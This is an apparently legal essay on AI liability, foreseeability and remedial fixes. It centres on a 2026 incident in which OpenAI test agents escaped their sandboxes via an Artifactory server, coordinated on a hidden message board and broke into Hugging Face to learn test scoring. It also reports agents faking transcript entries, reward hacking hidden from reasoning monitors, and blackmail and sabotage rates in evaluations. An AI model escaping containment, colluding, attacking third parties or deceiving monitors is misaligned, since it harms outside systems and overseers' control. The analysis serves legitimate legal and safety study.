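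#### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for work; and loss of data not used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves. Someone whose coding agent deleted their family pictures could claim, but a wedding photographer who lost clients' pictures in the same way could not.

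Most of the unintended behaviour in the trademark and defamation cases therefore falls outside the directive. Getty Images is a company, and damage to a person's reputation is not on the list. Other laws may still give a remedy when a faulty design causes only those harms.

### British law and the need for a physical product

The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the older European scheme and defines a product as "any goods or electricity". Software inside a physical object can count as a component, so a household robot that injures someone because of its AI model may be a defective product. Someone harmed by a chatbot on a website will probably have to rely on negligence or contract. In *St Albans v ICL* (1996), a Court of Appeal judge suggested that a disk carrying a program was goods but that the program itself was not.

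Whether the Act applies has little to do with control over the model. The Act probably does not apply to a model offered through a website, although the developer can watch, filter and update it. If a toy company buys the same model and builds it into a talking bear that never connects to the internet, the bear is a product, even though nobody can easily correct it after the sale. The Law Commission announced a review of the Act in 2025.

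### Buiten's proposal: match the rule to who controls the risk

Buiten would make control part of the definition of a defect. She starts from the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can reduce a risk most cheaply. The more easily a court's definition lets it find a defect, the closer the law comes in practice to strict liability rather than negligence. Buiten would therefore vary the rule according to the source of the harm, how much control the manufacturer and the user each had, and how well the user understood the risk. The examples in the last column below are invented.

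| Source of harm | Proposed rule | How it might arise with AI |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in individual units | Strict liability | A server loads a corrupted copy of a model |
| A serious risk in normal use that buyers cannot easily judge | Strict liability | A companion chatbot slowly deepens some users' delusions |
| A flaw in the design of the whole line | Liability if a safer design was worth its cost | A health chatbot has no check on doses |
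| A serious risk that buyers can easily see | No liability for the manufacturer | A user turns on a mode clearly labelled as deleting files without asking |
| Occasional minor accidents that no safer design would prevent | No liability for the manufacturer | A translation tool gets a menu wrong |
| Wear and tear | No liability for the manufacturer | A user keeps an outdated model for years after its replacement |
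| Misuse | The user bears the loss, unless the manufacturer could foresee the misuse and prevent it cheaply | A user switches off a confirmation step despite a clear warning |

Buiten argues that one standard should not govern every accident, because making a developer pay for a risk that only the user can avoid would give the user little reason to be careful. Where neither side fully controls a system, she would hold developers responsible for design and testing, and users responsible for monitoring the system where they can and for choosing to use it at all. Courts would use safety regulations and certification to help decide how much safety people can expect.

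However, the categories are hard to separate for AI models. The companion chatbot that deepens delusions presents a risk that buyers cannot judge, which suggests strict liability. The same behaviour is also a flaw in the design of the whole product line, for which the developer would be liable only if a safer design was worth its cost. If no such design existed, the developer would be liable under the first rule but not the second, and the source of the risk does not determine which rule applies. Buiten expects most AI defects to be design defects, so her scheme might lead courts to apply the more lenient rule to many dangers that users cannot see.

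Her argument for strict liability over manufacturing flaws also seems to apply to design. She argues that manufacturers who must pay even for unavoidable flaws have an incentive to invent better inspection methods. Developers who must pay for misbehaviour they cannot yet prevent have a similar incentive to look for better training methods, and there may be more left to discover about training models than about inspecting bottles. Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability holds back useful features applies here too.

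The argument that users have control is weakest in the cases that have reached court. An accountant who buys an AI agent can decide which files it may open and can check its work. A 14-year-old talking to a simulated lover has much less control, even though he chose to open the app. Suzanne Adams, by her estate's account, had none, because she was not the person using the chatbot.

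## What shows that a developer could have foreseen the behaviour?

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen Suzanne Adams's death depends on how specifically the death is described. If her estate's allegations are true, a careful developer might well have expected some users to act on delusions that ChatGPT had encouraged, but nobody could have expected this particular man to kill his mother.

AI agents raise the same problem. Anyone who has used one would expect it to exceed its instructions sometimes, but few people would have predicted that in July 2026 several hundred OpenAI agents would break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while trying to cheat in a test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court judging this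 claim would have to decide how broadly to describe the attack and then look at what OpenAI knew beforehand.

### How broadly should a court describe the harm?

Two court decisions about the same fire reached opposite results. In 1951 a ship called the *Wagon Mound* leaked furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire, and damaged the wharf and two moored ships. In *The Wagon Mound* (1961), the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, held that the company operating the ship was liable only for the kind of damage it could reasonably have foreseen. The company should have known that oil would foul the wharf, but on the evidence in that case it could not have known the oil would burn on water. The owners of the two damaged ships then sued with different evidence. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), the Privy Council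 found that a competent ship's engineer would have known of a small risk of fire, and held the same company liable.

The claimant therefore has to show that the kind of damage was foreseeable, but courts disagree about how narrowly to define a kind. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a paraffin lamp fell into a manhole that workmen had left open, and the explosion burned a boy. Nobody could have foreseen an explosion, but the House of Lords held that a foreseeable risk of burns was enough. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a lid slipped into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted over a worker a minute or two later. A splash was foreseeable, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as different in kind, and the worker lost. The two decisions are hard to reconcile, since both injuries were burns from an obvious source of heat.

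American courts also have to decide who was foreseeably at risk. In *Palsgraf v Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard knocked a parcel from a passenger's arms while helping him onto a train. The fireworks inside exploded, and Helen Palsgraf was hurt some distance away. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed her no duty of care, because nothing about the parcel suggested a danger to someone standing where she was. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty to the world at large, and that foreseeability matters later, in deciding how far liability should extend.

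The disagreement matters because a judge decides whether there was a duty, while a jury usually decides the rest. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that states such as Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider foreseeability when deciding on duty, but most still do, and many of those look closely at the particular injury. In those states, a developer may be able to end a case early by arguing that nobody could have predicted the exact failure. At the later stages, courts are often more willing to find harm foreseeable. For example, a New York court held in 1938 that a bystander's death was foreseeable after a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell on her while people were removing the taxi.

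### Is opacity the developer's own choice?

Some legal scholars want courts to describe AI harms broadly. According to Abungu, Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. Weil would apply this test at the proximate cause stage, when the court decides whether the harm is too remote from the careless act. Maarten Herbosch thinks existing negligence law needs only small adjustments, because a claimant can already succeed if a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm.

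Abungu would change the test for duty so that courts treat a personal injury as foreseeable if it results from people misusing an autonomous agent, or from the agent malfunctioning or pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery and the patient dies. The developer might argue that the mistake came from an unusual interaction between its software and the hospital's data. In some states that argument could end the case before a jury hears it. Under Abungu's rule the case would continue, and the developer could still argue later that it had taken reasonable care or that this death was unforeseeable.

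Abungu bases this justification on an idea from Andrew Selbst and colleagues. Engineers simplify a problem by specifying a system's inputs, its outputs and how the two are related, and leaving out everything else. The designer of a coffee machine, for example, thinks about water, beans and coffee but not about where the beans come from. AI developers make similar "abstraction choices". With reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the model learn how to earn it, giving up the ability to specify what it will do in every situation. They could use simpler systems whose reasoning people can follow, such as decision trees, but these are usually less capable. Abungu concludes that unpredictability should not excuse a developer from liability if the developer accepted it in exchange for better performance.

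One objection is that large neural networks are unpredictable by nature. Abungu finds this persuasive but only a partial answer, because developers still chose to use them. Another objection is that developers spend heavily on research into how their models work. Abungu replies that they put performance first and mostly do this research after choosing an opaque design. Developers may also point out that the whole industry builds models this way, but as the court told the tugboat owners in *The T.J. Hooper*, common practice is not always reasonable.

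However, nobody can build anything like ChatGPT out of decision trees. Many products can't be built without an opaque model, so the choice Abungu describes is often just the choice to build the product at all. Although that choice does not make any particular harm foreseeable, it gives the developer a reason to expect surprises, and therefore to restrict what an agent can access and to monitor what it does.

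The main objection to broad categories, as with the Law Commission's household robot, is that they make almost every accident foreseeable. Abungu answers that juries would still consider the details when deciding on carelessness and proximate cause. But Weil would broaden the test for proximate cause, so if a court followed both scholars, carelessness would be the only real limit on liability.

It is better to choose the level of description by asking what the developer needed to know to take the precaution that the claimant says was missing. A company that lets agents use a server connected to the internet needs to know that they might get out through it, but not whose computers they would attack next. An engineer who knew only that "agents may exceed their instructions" would not know what to fix.

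### What each kind of evidence proves

A developer has actual knowledge of a behaviour if its staff have seen or heard about it, and constructive knowledge if reasonable inquiry would have revealed it. An unread log of the behaviour can prove constructive knowledge, but only if a reasonable developer would have read it.

The best evidence is usually an earlier incident involving the same model in similar conditions. If staff knew about it, they knew the model could behave this way. But the earlier behaviour must also be similar to the later one. If an agent once deleted a file without asking, its developer has good reason to expect more deletions but little reason to expect a cyberattack.

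A developer's own evaluations are also evidence of what it could have foreseen. They can show how often a behaviour occurs, which a single incident cannot, but a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. If the developer published the results, it can hardly deny knowing them by that date. A test that finds no problem helps the developer only if it measured the behaviour in question. OpenAI's tests in April 2025, for example, looked good because none of them measured sycophancy. Treating internal tests as evidence against developers may discourage them from testing.

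Warnings from staff prove that someone in the company expected trouble. A message to the head of security that a named server gives agents a way onto the internet might be stronger evidence than any evaluation. General alarm is much weaker evidence. For example, the California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Their warning doesn't mention a specific model or fault, and it can help show what OpenAI foresaw in July only if the employees gave it before then.

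Incidents at competitors show that similar models can misbehave, though not that this developer's model will. If the incidents are public, they are good evidence of constructive knowledge. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. METR published that work in May 2026, so OpenAI could have read it before the attack.

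Published research is usually weaker evidence of foreseeability because the experiments are often small or artificial. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an experiment from about a decade earlier in which an AI playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. This is reward hacking, or earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend. The experiment gave developers reason to expect that AI systems would cheat, but not that they would break into another company.

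General statements about risk are the weakest evidence. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A company that has given such warnings cannot claim it never considered these attacks. But if such statements counted for much, the companies that spoke most openly about danger would be the easiest to sue.

### Hindsight

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. In an experiment that Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski published in 1995, participants considered whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About a quarter of those who did not know what would happen thought the precaution was worth taking. Among those told that there had been a flood, more than half thought the city had been negligent not to take it. Telling people to guard against hindsight made almost no difference.

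Dated records help because they show what staff could have seen on a given day. A court could also give an expert the records up to that day, without revealing what happened next, and ask what they would do. Those records would have to include false alarms. One alert about suspicious network traffic looks damning by itself, but much less so among five hundred similar alerts that turned out to be harmless.

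Even good records can mislead investigators who already know what to look for. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during the run. But by then OpenAI had improved its monitoring tool using what it learned from the attack, so the review does not prove that a careful developer would have found the same pattern with an ordinary check in June.

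The agents may also have altered the records, so an agent's own transcript is not always a reliable record of what it did. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the fakes they found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system rather than a court.

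### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a server that had internet access. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, including filters that block dangerous hacking. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

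From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own commands on 41 server processes and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and announced its involvement on 21 July.

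Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board inside Artifactory. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so their findings cannot settle whether OpenAI was careless. But several OpenAI researchers told them that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

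#### What OpenAI had seen before July

OpenAI's timeline is the best evidence of what it could have foreseen. On 8 May an agent in training received a task that needed files from the internet, but it could not reach the internet. It tried to break into Artifactory to get the files, and failed. By 26 May other agents had broken in. Around then an internal team saw both the message board and forbidden internet access.

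On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to communicate and move through the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded Artifactory, staff discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, blocked the flaws they had found and withdrew the agents' credentials. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

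The table compares five descriptions of what happened with the evidence that existed when the tests resumed.

| What OpenAI might have foreseen | Evidence by 7 July | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will try to get out of their sandboxes | Attempts since 8 May, and internet access that staff had seen | Actual knowledge |
| They will use Artifactory to do it | Agents had got out that way in May and taken control of the server in June | Strong, although OpenAI had blocked the known flaws |
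| They will help one another | One team had seen the message board in May, and security staff saw it in June | Actual knowledge among some staff |
| Once out, they will use other people's credentials | Agents had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 and 26 May | Constructive knowledge, if a reasonable developer would have checked |
| Hundreds of them will attack Hugging Face through flaws nobody knew about | No earlier attack of this kind or size | Weak |

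"Entirely foreseeable" is therefore close to the truth if it means that agents would escape through Artifactory and interfere with someone else's systems, but an exaggeration if it refers to the attack in all its detail. OpenAI's best reply is that it had repaired the server and the agents then found a different flaw. But agents had already defeated the same server in two different ways within about a month, so it was reasonable to expect another flaw, even if nobody could have said what it would be. Whether OpenAI could have contained the agents at an acceptable cost is a separate question.

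OpenAI also says that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand how significant it was. That probably doesn't excuse the mistake, because American law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. Robby Starbuck must meet a higher standard in his defamation case, where he has to prove what the particular people responsible for the statements knew. Even if a court counted only what the leaders knew, the claimant could argue that a careful company would have had a way to tell them what the team discovered in May.

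#### What California alleges

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, deliberately removed protections during training and testing, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. No court has ruled on them. OpenAI supports part of the case by admitting that it turned off safeguards and conceding that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

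Turning off safeguards made an attack more foreseeable if an agent got out, so OpenAI had more reason to keep agents from getting out. Turning them off does not by itself show carelessness, because a test can measure a model's full hacking ability only if the model tries to hack.

The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It claims the company disclosed only 28 of these incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). The gap may matter to the allegation that OpenAI misled the public, but it is little evidence of what the company could have foreseen, since a company can know about an incident without announcing it. The dates of the incidents matter more, because sixty before July would be powerful evidence that OpenAI should have expected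 another, while later incidents couldn't show what it could have foreseen in July.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The first point is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it is a poor defence on foreseeability, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI had good reason to expect it. The later improvements do not show what OpenAI could have foreseen.

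California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition (unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices) and public nuisance (conduct that harms or endangers the community), not for negligence. It wants civil penalties, any profits from the practices it objects to, and court orders changing how OpenAI operates. To prove that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive, the state would have to show that they were likely to mislead people, but not that anyone could have foreseen the attack.

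The nuisance claim may require more than foreseeability. In *People v ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint, a California appeal court required proof that the manufacturers had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing of the hazard. If courts apply a similar rule to AI testing, California would need to rely on what OpenAI's staff had actually seen, such as the forbidden internet access in May and the compromised server in July. Showing that OpenAI should have checked its logs would not be enough.

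## What shows that a developer could have suppressed the behaviour?

By July 2026 OpenAI had good reason to expect another escape through its Artifactory server, and repairing the server did not prevent one. Disconnecting the server probably would have, but the agents used it to install software, so this might have made some tests impossible. Whether OpenAI "could have suppressed" the escape depends on which measure is meant and what OpenAI would have had to give up.

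### What a court needs to measure

To decide whether a developer could have suppressed the behaviour, a court can ask how much less often it would have happened, what method would have achieved this, and whether anyone knew of that method at the time. It can also ask what the fix would have cost, how much useful behaviour the model would have lost, and whether the fix would have kept working on new prompts.

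Suppose the health chatbot sometimes gives a parent the adult dose of a painkiller. An expert asks it 2,000 questions about children's doses and gets 60 wrong answers. With a filter that checks doses against a published table, the chatbot gets three of the same questions wrong. On 2,000 new questions full of nicknames and misspellings, the filter cuts the errors from 60 to 12. An engineer can build the filter in a week, the table has been public for years, and the filter wrongly blocks 20 out of 10,000 ordinary health questions. With this evidence, the expert can answer every question above, and in states that require a reasonable alternative design, it could help to establish one.

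If r₀ is the rate of the behaviour without a measure and r₁ is the rate with it, the relative reduction is

(r₀ − r₁) / r₀.

The relative reduction is 95% on the original questions and 80% on the new ones. It is more useful for deciding whether the filter would have helped a particular claimant, while the difference, r₀ − r₁, is better for deciding whether the filter was worth its cost, because it gives the number of errors avoided.

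### A fair comparison

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so an expert has to run each prompt repeatedly, with and without the measure, and change nothing else. Rare behaviour needs many runs to test. The translation model drops the word "not" from about one long legal sentence in 50,000. If the errors in 500,000 sentences fell from ten to five with the measure in place, the drop could easily be due to chance, but a fall from 100 to 50 in five million sentences would be convincing evidence that the measure works.

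Comparing the model with an earlier version or a competitor's product is often easier. If one of them behaves better, then a better-behaved model is possible. But two models usually differ in many ways, and a fix that works on one may not work on the other. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that two models can adopt different values after identical fine-tuning if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. An expert who wants to rely on a competitor's method should therefore try it on the defendant's model.

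Hindsight is a problem here too, because anyone who has read a harmful conversation can write a filter that blocks it. The expert should use only techniques available at the time, settle the details of the fix before testing it, and include test conversations that played no part in its design.

### Taking hacking out of the training data

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, ran a comparison of this kind before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at exploiting software flaws during its later training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to publish and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

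Moonshot then tested how well the model could attack programs such as the Linux kernel through recently disclosed flaws. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the data left in solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%. Removing the data therefore undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

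The High Court treated Stability AI's power over its training data as indirect control over the watermarks. Moonshot had the same kind of power, but it gave Moonshot much less control over its model's hacking ability. A model learns to draw a watermark only from pictures that carry one, whereas it can probably learn much of what hacking requires from ordinary code. Moonshot could have removed more coding data, but customers want a model that can code. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it was still useful. To measure how much the removal of data reduced its coding ability, one would also need the score of a version trained on the full data.

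It would do little to help a claimant to cite DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on Moonshot's hacking test. The test also measures only how well a model can attack a program when told to. Removing the same data might have a larger or smaller effect on how often an agent attacks something without being told to.

### Passing the test without fixing the problem

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22% of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 invented dilemmas of the same kind in which the AI always behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and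 with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test can be weaker evidence of control than it appears. Researchers found that training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

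In another method, the researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This matched the best result on the original test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model also did better on a broader audit. A court that saw only the original test could not tell the two methods apart.

It also matters when Anthropic learned all this. The researchers published their methods in May 2026, a year after Claude 4 came out, and a claimant could hardly fault the company for not using a method that nobody had yet found. A claimant might succeed with a narrower criticism, that a careful developer would have noticed a gap in Claude 4's safety training before release. The training consisted almost entirely of chats, even though the model could also use tools and act on its own, and the researchers concluded that this gap was the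 main cause. When they added descriptions of tools to some of those chats, the model improved slightly faster on the dilemmas, although it never needed the tools.

### Searching for a fix

Once a developer can measure a fault, looking for a fix may now take little effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including sycophancy, deception and hallucination, in small open models with about two to seven billion weights. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, test it using about half an hour of computing time, see the score and try again.

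The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that went from 40% to 70% would therefore get 0.5. The researchers combined three to five tests of each fault so that a method got zero overall unless it improved every one. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also kept one test hidden from the agents, and for all ten faults the leading method beat the untrained model on it. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards a single test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, much as Anthropic had found with its dilemmas.

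Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so five agents working for two days would cost less than $1,000, not counting training compute or the work of building the tests. After August 2026, a developer with a known sycophancy problem will find it hard to argue that looking for a fix was too expensive.

A developer could still argue that the available fixes are partial. In two of the runs on sycophancy, the best method achieved only 23% and 29% of the possible improvement. The checks for side effects covered three areas, so a method could, for instance, have made a model worse at giving medical advice without anyone noticing. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would survive a lot of further training.

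Some evidence comes from a much larger model. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on a behavioural audit to 65%, using about 2,400 examples. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

The study's precautions against cheating would also be useful in court. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and could not change the description afterwards. Of 1,601 attempts, 39 involved cheating, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. An expert witness could likewise repeat a test in the hope of a better result, so the other side should be able to see every run.

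### Fewer signs, more misbehaviour

A fix can also appear to work because the misbehaviour has become harder to see. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any product, that penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer over the run. But signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that it did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

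If hacks increased at the same rate as the signs of them in the solutions, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from 11 to 46. A developer would therefore be wrong to present the 61% fall as proof that a fix worked, and a claimant would be wrong to present it as proof that a cheap fix existed, because misbehaviour can become less visible without becoming less frequent. Courts should prefer to count what a model did. For the coding agent that deletes backups, they should count the deleted backups rather than the times the agent writes about deleting them.

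Anthropic's training has affected its models' reasoning in the same way as Google's. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward signal while training its Mythos model, and the same error affected two earlier models. This makes innocent-looking reasoning weaker evidence that those models behaved well, though it doesn't prove that they hide anything.

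### The developer fixed it afterwards

Few claimants can pay for experiments like these. Their most striking evidence may be that the developer fixed the problem soon after the harm, which suggests that it could have done so before. American courts restrict evidence of such fixes, known as subsequent remedial measures, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer.

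Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot use a fix made after the harm to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. But the court may admit evidence of the fix for other purposes, including to prove that the developer had control over the model or that the precaution was feasible, if the developer denies either.

A developer can often keep a later fix out of evidence by admitting that it was possible. Maryland's highest court applied a similar rule in *Tuer v McDonald* (1997). A patient died after his doctors stopped his blood thinner ahead of heart surgery, and the hospital later changed its practice. The surgeon testified that restarting the drug would have been unsafe. The court held that he was defending his medical judgement, not denying that the alternative was feasible, so the jury could not hear about the change. A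 developer could similarly say that it could have installed a stricter filter but thought the filter would block too many harmless answers.

California is more generous to claimants in strict product liability cases. State law bars using later fixes to prove negligence, but in *Ault v International Harvester* (1974) the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not cover strict liability. The claimant blamed a crash on the aluminium gearbox of an off-road vehicle, and the manufacturer had later switched to iron. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would risk many more injuries and lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence out of one case.

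The same fix may therefore be admissible in one court but not in another. The estates of Suzanne Adams and her son have separate cases against OpenAI, hers in California state court and his in federal court. If OpenAI improved how ChatGPT responds to delusions at some point after the two deaths, the state jury could hear about the change as evidence of a design defect, but the federal jury normally could not unless OpenAI disputed that the change had been feasible.

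#### The GPT-4o update

Whether a developer's fix can be used as evidence against it can depend on when the harm happened. In April 2025, OpenAI responded to complaints about its sycophantic GPT-4o update by changing the system prompt on a Sunday night and starting to restore the old version on Monday. In federal court, Rule 407 would prevent a user harmed on the Saturday before from using either step to prove that OpenAI had been negligent or that the update was defective. The rule would not stop the user from showing how the old version answered the same prompts, without mentioning that OpenAI later restored it, because that version existed before the harm. If the harm happened on Monday afternoon instead, the rule would not exclude the change to the system prompt, which OpenAI had already made.

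OpenAI's published explanation of what went wrong might also be admissible. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the rule against using a later fix as evidence of fault does not exclude the analysis that comes before the fix.

The withdrawal proves only that OpenAI could reduce the sycophancy by giving up the whole update. To show that OpenAI could have removed the sycophancy and kept the update's improvements, a claimant would need a version that did both.

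#### Later fixes in England

English law has no equivalent of Rule 407, but judges have long been cautious about this kind of evidence. In a railway case in 1869, Baron Bramwell mocked the idea that "because the world gets wiser as it gets older, therefore it was foolish before".

According to A&O Shearman, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a company is more likely to have assumed a duty of care if it has already issued updates to deal with risks. The law firm finds this surprising but notes some support in *Tulip Trading* (2023), where a cryptocurrency owner said its holdings had been stolen. The Court of Appeal thought it arguable that the developers of the underlying software owed the owner duties, because they controlled the code and actively corrected its faults.

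### Would it have prevented this harm?

Even if a fix was practicable, the claimant must normally prove that it would probably have prevented this particular harm. A starting point is the percentage by which the fix reduces the rate of the behaviour. If the fix never causes the behaviour itself, that percentage is the chance that it would have prevented a randomly chosen instance. A fix that cuts the rate by more than half would therefore probably have prevented such an instance.

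| Measure | Rate without it | Rate with it | Instances prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot removes security data | 90.5% | 81% | 10% |
| Anthropic trains on dilemmas like the test | 22% | 15% | 32% |
| Anthropic adds ethical reasoning to those examples | 22% | 3% | 86% |
| Anthropic trains on documents about its principles and stories of well-behaved AIs (blackmail only) | 65% | 19% | 71% |

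On these figures, a victim of a hacker who used Moonshot's uncut model could not show that removing the data would probably have stopped the attack, because about nine in ten such attacks would have succeeded anyway. American courts have used similar arithmetic in drug cases. In *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk.

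A measure's average success rate may not apply to the claimant, however. A filter that catches 90% of dangerous answers overall might miss most of those written in teenage slang, which would matter if the claimant was a teenager. A rate per conversation can also overstate how much a measure would help a frequent user. Suppose a measure cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 22% to 3% per conversation. Over 50 independent conversations, the chance of receiving at least one harmful answer would fall only from nearly 100% to 78%.

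A better test is to replay the claimant's own conversation, using the kind of simulation the taskforce has in mind. An expert would load the old model with its original settings and system prompt, give it the conversation up to the harmful answer, and generate the next answer 1,000 times with the missing guardrail and 1,000 times without. If 400 answers were harmful without the guardrail and 60 with it, the guardrail would probably have prevented the harmful answer. The claimant would then have to prove that the answer led to the injury.

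Replays work well for one wrong dose or one deleted folder. They work much less well for a months-long relationship with a chatbot, because a different answer would have changed what the user wrote next. Another model could play the user, but the longer the simulated conversation continued, the more the result would depend on that model's predictions of the user's replies.

In such cases an English claimant might instead rely on the rule in *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956). A worker developed a lung disease from dust, only some of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because that dust had contributed materially to the disease. Someone whose delusions grew over months might similarly argue that a chatbot's flattery contributed to the illness, even if loneliness and lack of sleep did too. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the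 final version of the taskforce's statement expands on this approach. Courts may follow the statement, since English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*.

### When the records are missing

If the developer has not kept the conversation or the old model, an English court may draw inferences in the claimant's favour, as the taskforce suggests. There is a precedent in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where a seaman claimed that noise on board had damaged his hearing. His employer should have measured the noise but never did. The Court of Appeal held that when a defendant's breach of duty makes the claimant's case hard to prove, the judge may accept the claimant's account. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that should have tested its chatbot for sycophancy and did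 not.

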